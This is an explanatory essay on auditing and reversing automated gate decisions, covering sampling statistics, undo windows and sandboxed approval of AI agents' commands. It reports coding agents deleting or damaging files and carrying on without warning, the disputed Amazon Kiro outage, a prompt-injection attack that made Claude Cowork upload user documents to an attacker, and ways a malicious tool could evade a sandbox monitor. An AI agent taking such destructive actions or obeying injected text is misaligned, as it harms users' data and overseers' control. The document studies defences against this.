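### The Oversight Board and faster human review

The Oversight Board has been asking Meta for human review of automated removals since its first rulings. In 2021, it ruled on an Instagram post from Brazil that showed symptoms of breast cancer. Software had removed the post for nudity, although Meta's rules allowed such images to raise awareness of the disease. Meta restored the post only after the Board took the case. The Board blamed a lack of human oversight and recommended that users be able to appeal to a person when software removes a post under the nudity rules.

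Human review of each appeal protects only the people who appeal, unless someone also uses the results to correct the gate. Meta did not do this with the Colombian cartoon until the Board took the case. Account closures have had less outside scrutiny than posts. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* announces that the Board will, for the first time, review the company's approach to disabling accounts.

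Under pressure from Brazil's electoral court, Meta offered to have a person review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. The campaigns would not need to notice the restriction or appeal it, and a two-hour limit suits an election far better than a six-month one. But the offer covered only those accounts, so a protest group or a Senate candidate's page for Latino voters would still have had to wait for Meta to notice the mistake.

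## Auditing a gate by sampling

A person can check every restriction on a few campaign accounts, but not every decision a large gate makes. In a *sampling audit*, people later review a sample of the gate's decisions. If the sample is random, they can use it to estimate the gate's error rate, which they can't do from an overturn rate.

US states have audited their unemployment insurance decisions this way for decades. According to the US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, each state draws a random sample of its benefit payments and denials every week. Trained investigators reconstruct each claim, using information from claimants, employers and others, and determine what the state should have done. Most states check about 480 payments a year and 150 denials of each of three types.

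Auditors should judge a case before they learn what the gate decided. Otherwise they may drift towards its decision, as the Greek teachers did towards the proposed grade. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used an AI pipeline to label 19,405 publications, then had a person label a sample of 1,000 without seeing the AI's labels or reasons. Based on the results, the paper multiplied one of the pipeline's main counts by 0.415, cutting it by more than half.

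### From a sample to an error rate

If auditors check n random decisions and find no errors, the true error rate p may still be above zero. The chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. For example, the bound is about 1% after 300 decisions with no errors, and about 0.1% after 3,000.

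For Vercel's 671 unreviewed changes with no reverts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.45% on the revert rate, compared with 0.57% from the Wilson interval. The rule of three puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side, while the Wilson interval splits it between the upper and lower sides.

When auditors do find errors, the Wilson interval avoids a flaw in the more common "plus or minus" calculation. The US Department of Labor has published a sample report on denials for a placeholder state called "ZZ":

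| Reason for denial | Denials in the year | Denials audited | Improper, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary (such as too little past pay) | 24,304 | 128 | 11.55% ± 5.95 |
| Separation (how the job ended) | 29,674 | 131 | 0.76% ± 1.48 |
| Other eligibility rules | 63,255 | 132 | 11.78% ± 5.92 |

The middle row records one error in 131 cases. Its interval runs from −0.72% to 2.24%, although an error rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval for the same result is 0.1% to 4.2%, so the true rate could be almost twice the reported upper limit.

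The table also shows why auditors have to weight their results. They checked about the same number of each type of denial, but the last type is more than twice as common as either of the others. Pooling the audited cases gives an overall improper denial rate of 8.0%. Weighting each type's rate by its number of denials gives 8.9%, which raises the estimate by about 1,100 improper denials a year.

### How long it takes to find one error

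A hypothetical gate passes 10,000 items a day, 0.1% of them harmful, and auditors check a random 1% of the passes. Each day, 10 harmful items get through and the auditors check 100 items. The chance that n audited items include at least one harmful item is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This reaches 95% at about 3,000 audited items, which takes 30 days, and about 300 harmful items have passed by then.

That calculation assumes that auditors recognise every harmful item they see. If they recognise only half, the time doubles:

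| Share of harmful items that auditors recognise | Audits needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Days | Harmful items passed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,995 | 30 | 300 |
| 50% | 5,990 | 60 | 600 |
| 14% | 21,400 | 214 | 2,140 |

The last row uses the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's coding study. Auditors who have time and aren't trying to finish a program of their own should do better, but they get tired too, and almost everything they read is harmless.

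Even if the auditors find nothing in a month's sample of 3,000 items, by the rule of three the error rate could still be 0.1%, which is the rate that lets ten harmful items through every day. Auditing 10% of passes would reduce the wait to three days and the harmful passes to about 30, but the auditors would have to read 1,000 items a day.

### Choosing what to audit

Auditors can find errors sooner by looking where errors are likely or costly. *Stratified sampling* divides decisions into groups and audits some groups more heavily than others. Suppose the invented gate's own risk score puts 1,000 of its 10,000 daily passes near the threshold, including eight of the ten harmful ones. If auditors spent 90 of their 100 daily checks on those 1,000, they would have a 95% chance of finding an error within about four days instead of 30, after about 40 harmful passes.

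In this design, each audited borderline item represents about 11 items, and every other audited item represents 900. Auditors who left out these weights would report an error rate of about 0.7%, seven times the true rate.

The drawback is that auditors check only ten of the gate's confident passes a day. If they find no errors in a month, or 300 checks, the error rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, which would be 90 harmful items a day. Models can be confidently wrong, as Kohli's panel was on about 9% of its unanimous verdicts, so a company shouldn't move nearly all of its auditing to the borderline cases. For some decisions, it is better to choose what to audit by the possible damage than by the gate's confidence. For example, a company could audit every deletion on a shared server but only a small share of file edits.

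*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts the amount of auditing automatically. An expert reviews every decision below a confidence threshold and spot-checks a random share of the rest. Each error the expert finds is weighted by one divided by its chance of being reviewed, so an error found in a 1% spot check counts as 100. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold sharply, which sends more decisions to the expert. An error below the threshold, which the expert would have seen anyway, lowers it slightly.

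The method keeps the share of errors that escape review close to a target, even if the confidence scores are poor. The gap between that share and the target is at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / n

where n is the expected number of errors the AI makes and η sets how quickly the threshold moves. With 1% spot checks, 1/γ is 100. The invented gate makes ten errors a day, so it would need at least 200 days before the formula could guarantee a gap of five percentage points or less. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can be weak when errors are rare. In their two tests on harmful requests to language models, 30% and 21% of the responses counted as errors. Their expert also corrects each reviewed decision before it becomes final, so the low-confidence reviews are really a form of escalation, and only the spot checks resemble a later audit.

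Passes and blocks need separate samples, because an audit of passes can't find false blocks. If the invented gate also blocks 200 items a day, 5% of them wrongly, a 1% sample would include two blocks a day, and it would take about a month to have a 95% chance of finding a wrong one. Checking 20 blocks a day would reduce that to three days. The American unemployment programme has payment accuracy data going back to 1988, but it did not start auditing denials until August 2001.

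### Raising an alarm early

If auditors report once a month, a sudden fault can do harm for weeks before anyone hears of it. Testing each day's sample separately can reveal a fault sooner, but it also gives more chances for false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a gate that is working normally will set off at least one in 79% of 30-day months (1 − 0.95³⁰).

A *sequential test* combines the evidence from all the days and accounts for repeated checking. Suppose the example gate's usual error rate is 0.1%, and the company wants to know quickly if it rises to 1%. The test keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each error auditors find multiplies the score by 10, because an error is ten times as likely at the higher rate. Each correct pass multiplies it by 0.991, because a correct pass is slightly less likely at that rate. The company investigates when the score reaches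 20. If the true rate stays at 0.1%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks.

Two errors within the first 180 or so audited items trigger an investigation. If the error rate had just risen to 1%, the audit would find two errors within two days slightly more than half the time. In those two days, the gate would have passed about 200 harmful items, compared with 3,000 over a month.

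But the score keeps falling while the gate works well, so after a few good weeks it would respond slowly to a new fault. The company can fix this by never letting the score fall below 1. It then loses the 5% guarantee and should expect a false alarm roughly every two months, which seems acceptable if the gate's errors are hard to undo.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) uses repeated testing to decide when a gate may start. Analysts keep deciding a group of transactions until random audits support automating it, with separate limits for wrong approvals and wrong blocks. Because the company checks the evidence repeatedly, Deng makes each check stricter than the one before. In the simplest case, with a single group and no errors in n audits, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3.5/n at the first check and 10.3/n at the thirtieth, compared with 3/n for a single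 planned check.

Deng simulated this on three sets of financial transactions, assuming that error rates did not change over time. The system could automate 84%, 67% and 81% of decisions, but people still had to review 24%, 46% and 43% of all transactions. These figures imply that auditors rechecked roughly 10%, 20% and 30% of the automated decisions, far more than the 1% in the worked example. Sparse audits delayed automation because evidence built up slowly, while very heavy audits eventually created more work than they saved.

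### Checking the auditors

Gibbs and colleagues assume that the expert is always right. If auditors make mistakes and the company knows how often, it can correct the estimate:

true rate = (o − f) / (s − f)

Here o is the share of audited items that auditors call harmful, s is the share of harmful items they recognise, and f is the share of harmless items they wrongly call harmful. If s is 50%, f is 0.5% and the true share of harmful items is 0.1%, auditors will call about 0.55% of items harmful, and the formula corrects that to 0.1%.

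But when harm is rare, a small error in f can make the corrected estimate badly wrong. If the company believed that f was 0.4% instead of 0.5%, it would estimate a true rate of 0.3%, three times the actual rate. A second person can remove most of these false alarms with little work by rechecking what auditors flag, which would be only about 16 items a month. Finding the harmful items that auditors overlooked is harder, because nobody knows which ones they are.

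Airports deal with this through *threat image projection*, software that adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The software records whether the security officer notices, then tells the officer that the threat was fictional. In the EU, officers who notice too few of these images have to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

An audit queue can include known errors in the same way. If a company planted five a day and auditors caught 75 of 150 in a month, the Wilson interval for their detection rate on such items would be 42% to 58%. The company would have to exclude the planted items when estimating the gate's own error rate.

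Planted errors are a good test only if they resemble real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The officers judged 34% unrealistic, for example because a gun lay in plain view on top of a small purse or a threat appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe. Officers at the airport had caught 88% of the fictional threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real threats they would catch. By contrast, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests and perhaps from very different threats, but a company should be cautious about assuming that a gate that catches planted errors will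 catch real ones as well.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so planted errors can also make them more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search screens of letters for a rare T or O. In one experiment with 32 participants, adding screens with known targets and feedback raised detection of the ordinary targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

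In another of their experiments, all the extra screens showed the same letter. Participants became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other one. An auditor who repeatedly sees planted scam adverts may therefore get better at spotting scams but not a new kind of abuse.

Chen and Howe (2016) were less successful in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They replaced a second human reader with a large number of known targets, which raised the share of screens with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and the study found no convincing evidence that they had become better at distinguishing screens with targets from screens without them. The method was held to a demanding standard, two readers for every image, and the participants were not radiologists. For an audit, some extra false alarms are acceptable if a second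 person checks whatever the auditors flag.

Somebody also has to collect the results. In 2016, GAO reported that in every year it examined, airports had failed to submit their threat-image results to the US security agency's national database, partly because the software was incompatible. This limited the agency's use of the results to improve training.

### When a block hides the outcome

An auditor can judge a blocked post by reading it, but nobody can tell from a refused loan application whether the applicant would have repaid. This is the *selective labels* problem, which arises when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalising it in machine learning, and links it to an older problem in medicine. If doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients who look ill,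 the results don't show how many of the others were ill. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found examples in hiring, policing, credit and content moderation.

A lender that evaluates its gate only on the loans it granted can get a badly misleading result, because it sees which borrowers defaulted but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often can't solve this. These corrections usually give extra weight to observed cases that resemble the missing ones. If the lender refuses everyone with a score below 500, it has no loans below that score to reweight.

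Expert judgment can fill part of the gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using cases on which experts decide consistently. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses specialists' estimates of how patients would have recovered in cases where treatment decisions hid the real outcome. But if the experts tend to make the same mistakes as the gate, their estimates will make those mistakes look correct.

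A more direct remedy is to let a small random share of blocked cases through. A lender that refuses 2,000 applicants a month could grant 1% of them a loan anyway, which would produce 240 loans in a year. If 144 of those borrowers repaid, the 95% Wilson interval for the repayment rate among everyone it refused would be 54% to 66%. The lender would also have made 96 bad loans, so it might start with small amounts. The choice has to be random, because loan officers who picked the most promising applicants would bring back the original bias.

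Releasing blocked items to test a gate is ethical only if the worst likely outcome is limited and the people it could harm have some protection. A company could release a few blocked code changes on a quiet day, with engineers ready to revert them. It shouldn't release a command that might leak customer data, or a post that may exploit a child. Commands can be run in a sandbox, as Wu and colleagues proposed, which can reveal some of their effects without the damage. For most posts, careful human review is enough, because reviewers can judge a post by its content.

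The unemployment audit investigates denials without paying the claims, which works because eligibility depends mostly on facts that already exist. But the evidence on denials is thinner than on payments. In the 2024 figures, investigators did not interview the claimant in 41–56% of denial cases, depending on the type, compared with 19% of payment cases. They also check only the reason the state gave for the denial, not whether the person met the other requirements.

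### After a model or prompt update

A clean audit applies only to the version of the gate that made the audited decisions. If a company audits 2,900 decisions from an old version and 100 from a new one and finds no errors, pooling them gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate. The 100 decisions from the new version alone give a bound of about 3%.

Even a well-meant change of wording can matter that much. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested different instructions on two small language models, with 30 cases per task. Adding general-purpose rules to the prompt lowered one model's score for answering with supplied sources from 26 to 9. Stricter instructions about output format helped both models extract data. Larger models may be less sensitive, but the experiment shows that an edit can help with one task and badly damage another.

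Commey also notes that vendors sometimes update models without giving them a new version number. A company that uses a vendor's model as a gate should therefore pin the model version where the vendor allows it, and store the model version, prompt and threshold with every decision. Otherwise auditors may not know which version of the gate they have measured.

Commey recommends running a fixed set of 50–200 test cases after every change. These tests would expose a collapse like the one in the experiment, but even 200 cases without an error rule out only error rates above 1.5%. To compare two versions more precisely, a company can run both on the same 10,000 stored items. If they agree on 9,900, any difference in their error rates comes from the other 100, so people need to judge only those. Because a language model may change some verdicts when rerun, the company should also run the old version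 twice to see how much disagreement is normal. Replaying stored items can't show how people will adapt to the new gate.

Error rates can also change without an update, as fraudsters learn or the mix of cases shifts. Deng proves that past audits can't guarantee anything about current decisions without an assumption about how fast the error rate can change. Until the outcomes of today's automated decisions are known, the records are consistent with all of those decisions being right or all of them being wrong.

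Deng's method therefore adds an allowance for the age of the evidence. If a company assumes that its error rate can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points a day, and its audited decisions are 30 days old on average, an upper bound of 0.1% becomes 0.4%. The company has to choose the daily figure before looking at the audit results, and a figure that is too low makes the guarantee too optimistic. The allowance makes little sense after a change of model or prompt, because the error rate can jump suddenly. The company then needs new audits, and until it has them, it should have people make the decisions it can't undo.

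### Errors that auditors find too late

The unemployment programme's investigators code a payment or denial as "technically proper due to finality rules" when they disagree with it but state law no longer allows anyone to change it. *Workers Denied* (2025), by the American workers' rights group NELP, quotes the government's aim for these audits, which is to "identify system-wide problems, so that when corrected, future errors can be prevented".

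That aim mainly helps people who apply later. In the sample report for state ZZ, investigators reviewed 391 of about 117,000 denials and found roughly 31 improper ones, but the rates imply about 10,500 in total. If the 31 shared a cause, such as a misread wage record, the state could search for other denials with the same fault and reopen those the law still allows it to change. If the invented gate had been approving transfers of confidential files, shutting it down on day 30 would prevent the next ten leaks, but the company still would not control the 300 files that had already left.

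## Undoing a wrong decision

People can undo a wrong decision only if they notice it before the undo window closes. If a company keeps deleted files for 30 days, it can't recover a file when no one notices the mistaken deletion until day 31.

A simple model puts a price on this. Let t be the number of days until someone notices the mistake, W the length of the undo window, R the cost of the repair, h the harm done per day until then, and L the full permanent loss. One wrong decision costs

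R + h × t if t ≤ W, or L if t > W

Suppose a repair costs $500, harm builds up at $100 a day and the permanent loss is $50,000. Out of ten mistakes, people notice six almost at once and three after ten days, and they never notice the other one.

| Undo window | Six noticed at once | Three noticed after ten days | One never noticed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $500 each | $50,000 each | $50,000 | $20,300 |
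| 30 days | $500 each | $1,500 each | $50,000 | $5,750 |

The longer window cuts the average cost by 72%. To save as much through accuracy alone, engineers would have to cut the gate's miss rate from, say, 20% to below 6%. Extending the window to 90 days would save nothing more, because the only permanent loss left comes from the mistake nobody notices. Faster detection can replace a longer window. If people noticed the three slow mistakes within a day, the average cost with a one-day window would be at most $5,480. But an audit that takes a month to find its first error, like the one in the earlier example, would be too late to undo any mistakes with a one-day window.

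Sometimes the chance to undo a wrong decision is gone before anyone can react. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the reports included this information, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, later in 10% and never in 8%. 40% of the harm was unrecoverable. If these figures describe similar cases, at least a fifth involved harm that users noticed immediately but couldn't fully undo.

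People rarely report harm they haven't noticed, so the real share of late and missed cases is probably higher. The agents gave little warning, carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports that described their reaction.

### What an undo has to restore

An "undo" command doesn't guarantee that everything goes back to how it was. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full, the person or agent undoing the action must be able to put it back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the change. They sort agents' actions into five classes:

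| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a public web page |
| Restorable | Putting back the saved state | Editing a private file that has a copy |
| Compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost | Cancelling a booking for a fixed fee |
| Hard to recover | Another person's help, or effort without a clear limit | Removing someone's access |
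| Irreversible | Nothing works | Sending a confidential file to a stranger |

The idea of compensation comes from database research. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces it to the *saga pattern* of 1987, in which each step of a long process has a matching step that offsets it. The offset can be incomplete. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification, which doesn't help a person who has already acted on the notification.

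Even an exact restoration can destroy work that other people have done in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, let someone else edit another paragraph, and then undid the agent's change. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, that method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The later an undo comes, the more work it may destroy, and the loss model leaves out this drawback of a longer undo window.

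Classifying actions is also harder than the table suggests. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents use, with AI help. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools, again with AI suggestions, and agreed with the draft on only 75. In most of the disagreements, Sufi put the tool in a more severe class. Before a company lets an agent act alone because a tool is labeled "restorable", it should test the recovery on its own systems.

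### Keeping the window open

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for building undo into AI agents. It argues that people can judge an action's result more easily than the code that produces it, so it can make sense to act first and check afterwards. The paper's system, GoEx, pairs each action with one that reverses it.

GoEx can undo a database change in two ways. It can hold the change open until the user accepts it, which guarantees a clean reversal but may make other users wait. Or it can apply the change at once and ask a language model to write the reversing command, which is faster but works only if the command is correct. GoEx can test the command on a small copy first. The paper describes a design and doesn't measure how often the undo works.

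*Delayed execution* leaves time to stop an action before it takes effect. Some email services hold a message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it, and RADAR's delay before merging works the same way. The delay helps only if somebody looks at the item during that time, and it is poorly suited to urgent actions.

With *soft deletion*, the system hides an item but keeps it for a while. GoEx can save a copy of an email before deleting it, but the copy doesn't help if the agent can delete that too. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git, the most widely used version control system, stores a project's history in an ordinary folder that an agent can erase. Git also doesn't track files the user has set it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones.

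*Gradual release* limits how many people a bad change reaches. Engineers give a new version to perhaps 1% of users, watch for errors, and return to the old version if something breaks. The trial can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of including anyone affected. Returning to the old version also can't recover a sale that failed in the meantime.

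Another approach is to replace a severe automatic response with a milder one. If a classifier flags a request to an AI model as possibly helpful to a hacker, the provider could send the request to a weaker model instead of closing the account. A user flagged by mistake then gets a poorer answer but keeps their account. However, if the provider doesn't tell them about the switch, they may rely on the poorer answer without knowing there is a decision to appeal. If the flag was correct, the weaker model may still give the hacker useful help.

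### Staging an agent's changes

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps all of an agent's changes in a separate area. The agent works as if its changes were real, but only the user can commit them, and until then the user's files stay as they were. After each command, the agent receives a list of what changed and can return to an earlier snapshot. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files in protected places.

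The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job, such as when a deployment script deleted the source folder.

On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of user interactions per task from 0.9 to 0.4, with about the same success rate.

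Zhong and colleagues count the three accepted cases as correctable because the user could still reject the changes, but no one reviewed the changes in the experiment. Users who checked a list of changed files as loosely as Anthropic's testers checked commands would approve much of the damage.

### Caper

Caper, the system that Wu and colleagues propose, has a second model check the changes before they become permanent. It handles each shell command in four steps:

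1. It takes a snapshot of the sandbox, runs the command there with no network access, and withholds the output from the agent.
2. It records what the command did and condenses this into a short report. The report covers lasting changes to files, attempts to connect to other computers, the command's output, and any reading of passwords or other protected data.
3. A language model, the approver, compares these effects with what the user asked for.
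4. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the new state and gives the agent the output. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason, so that it can try something safer.

Condensing the raw record of a command matters because the record is typically about 60 kilobytes, nearly all of it irrelevant. The median report is under one kilobyte.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 tasks in which just carrying out a reasonable request can leak a password, delete data or weaken security. The second has their own 102 tasks with a destructive tool and the 102 harmless twins.

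| System | SABER: harm | SABER: safely completed | Hidden damage: harm | Hidden damage: safely completed | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The other four systems, which judge commands from text and fixed rules, left harm in 15.0–18.8% of SABER tasks and 62.7–94.1% of the hidden-damage tasks.

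The researchers measured YoloFS's 35.3% on staged files that no user had reviewed yet, so a careful user could still have rejected the damage. The result suggests that an agent is an unreliable judge of its own changes. The agent went back to an earlier snapshot in 66 of the 102 tasks, and damage remained in three of those. In the 36 tasks where it never went back, damage remained in 33.

Seeing the real effects helped mainly by preventing false blocks. Wu and colleagues gave the same approver different information about the hidden-damage tasks:

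| What the approver received | Harm | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

An approver with only a prediction prevented at least as much harm, but did so by blocking most of the harmless commands too. Observation doesn't make up for poor judgment, though. With a weaker model as approver, the report cut the share of twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9% but did not reduce harm.

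The fairest comparison between Caper and auto mode kept the agent and the approver model the same and replaced only Claude Code's built-in check with Caper. Harm on SABER dropped from 14.8% of tasks to 10.0%, and harm on the hidden-damage tasks dropped from 62.7% to 6.9%.

Each system attempted each task only once, but gaps this large are probably not due to chance. On SABER, the 95% intervals are 5.0–9.1% for Caper and 12.2–18.0% for auto mode, the next best system. Wu and colleagues also corrected SABER's scoring rules because they found that the rules classified too many commands as harmful. Under the original rules, Caper's rate was 9.0% and the next best system's was 16.0%.

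The hidden-damage tasks are a more favourable test for Caper, because its designers built them from 13 small projects to contain harm that only observation reveals. Neither set of tasks includes an attacker who knows about Caper. A malicious tool could detect the sandbox and do no damage there, or split its damage across several commands that each look harmless.

With Caper, the agent safely completed fewer SABER tasks than it did with no approval, because it more often declined or stopped to ask. Approval took about three seconds per command, and the cost per task roughly tripled, from $0.006 to $0.019.

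### Effects that leave the sandbox

A snapshot is a copy of the state inside the sandbox, and a rollback restores that copy. If a command has already sent a password to an outside server, the rollback doesn't change anything on that server. It may make things worse by erasing every trace of what happened from the sandbox, so an agent that made a payment before the rollback could make it again. Waghmare and Sufi describe a system called ACRFence that keeps a separate record of irreversible effects to limit such repeats.

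Caper avoids the problem by cutting off the network while it tests a command. An attempt to send data fails, and the approver sees the intended destination and the files the program had read beforehand. But some commands are meant to have outside effects, such as publishing a new version of a program. Caper can't observe those effects without letting them happen, so the approver has to decide in advance, as with an ordinary gate.

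Companies can let a sandbox reach a few trusted addresses, but an address that looks safe may be open to uses its owner didn't intend. Anthropic allowed Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, to contact Anthropic's own servers, which it needs to function. An outside report then showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload, as designed, because it went to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

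Repairing external effects also requires knowing which ones to repair. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that undoing external effects is rarer still. Suppose an agent saves the wrong bank details and uses them for months. Correcting the details takes a minute, but most of the systems in the survey would have no list of the payments that relied on them.

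### Amazon's disputed outages

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by GeekWire. Four people familiar with the outage said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a repost of the newspaper's text, adds that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Employees also described a second outage involving an AI tool.

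Amazon says the cause was user error. It says someone had misconfigured a role, a set of access permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. The company calls the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

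These accounts differ mainly about who was to blame. In both, an action went ahead with more access than it should have had. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which would help whether a person or an agent proposed the action. If the newspaper's sources are right, engineers could reverse the deletion by rebuilding the environment, but it was unavailable for 13 hours.

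A second dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* (The Decoder) cites the Financial Times on an internal briefing that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", linked to AI-assisted changes. It reports that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for such changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

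Amazon responds that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon describes the meeting about the outages as routine and denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It told Rogelberg (2026, *Proceed with caution*) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

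Some later reporting may fit both accounts. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two reviews for changes to 335 critical systems. If that rule applied to all changes, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI. If Amazon's version of the incident is right, the AI output was only advice that a person acted on.

The outages also show that a rollback can't undo all the harm. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, a fault on 2 March reportedly led to 120,000 lost orders. Repairing the checkout couldn't recover sales from customers who had already bought the item elsewhere.

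### What an open choice is worth

In the 1970s, economists explained why it can be better to postpone a decision that nobody can reverse. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on a natural area when its future value is uncertain. Building can't be undone, whereas a planner who preserves the area can still build on it later. If the planner will learn more about the area's value in the meantime, preserving it has an extra benefit that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry (1974) independently reached a similar result, which he called the *irreversibility effect*. Both results hold even if the planner isn't averse to risk.

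The extra benefit of keeping a choice open is often called *option value*. Suppose an agent can delete old files and save $100 in storage, but there is a 5% chance that somebody needs them and losing them costs $1,500. Deleting them now is worth $25 on average (100 − 0.05 × 1,500), so a gate that compares averages would approve it.

Now suppose that the company first hides the files for 30 days, at a cost of $10, and that anyone who needs them will complain in that time. In 95% of cases it then deletes them and saves $100. In the other 5% it restores them and saves nothing. Waiting is worth $85 (0.95 × 100 − 10), or $60 more than deleting at once. The company should be willing to pay up to $70 for the wait.

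All of that value depends on people noticing within the 30 days that files they need are missing. If only one in ten of them would notice, the wait would be worth $7, less than it costs. An undo window may look like a safeguard even when nobody is checking for mistakes, but in that case it mostly adds storage costs.

Delay also costs money on every legitimate item, but it helps only with the few harmful ones. Suppose a gate passes 10,000 items a day, ten of them harmful. If a one-day delay costs $2 per item, the company pays $20,000 a day. If people catch six of the ten during the delay, and each would have cost $5,000, the delay saves $30,000 and is worthwhile. If they catch only three, it saves $15,000, which is less than the company pays for it.

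A company can reduce this burden by delaying only the actions it can't undo, but that may save people less work than expected. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs, they found that their reversibility rules would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes.

Reversibility has other drawbacks. Patil and colleagues warn that keeping many versions of a system takes a lot of memory and computing power. Files that a company keeps after "deleting" them can still leak, which may be what the customer who requested the deletion wanted to prevent. Reviewers may also check less carefully if they believe that someone can reverse a mistake later.

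Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Arrow and Fisher's argument works because an undeveloped valley can still be developed next year. But a benefit claimant whose payment is on hold may lose a home, and a campaign page that stays offline for a week can miss the election. The agency or platform then has no safe default and must compare two permanent losses. A benefits agency could pay part of a claim while it investigates, which protects an honest claimant from the worst of the delay and limits the agency's loss if the claim is false.

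## Setting the threshold for escalation

A gate can hand a case to a person when a wrong pass and a wrong block would both do lasting harm. But review costs money, and the person may also be wrong, so escalation is worthwhile only for some cases. The *escalation threshold* is the estimated risk at which a gate escalates a case instead of deciding it.

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a system that sorts items into classes should decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c for declining, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the two-class case, where the cut-offs are probabilities of c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, a gate would pass items with less than a 20% risk of being harmful, block those above 80% and leave the rest undecided.

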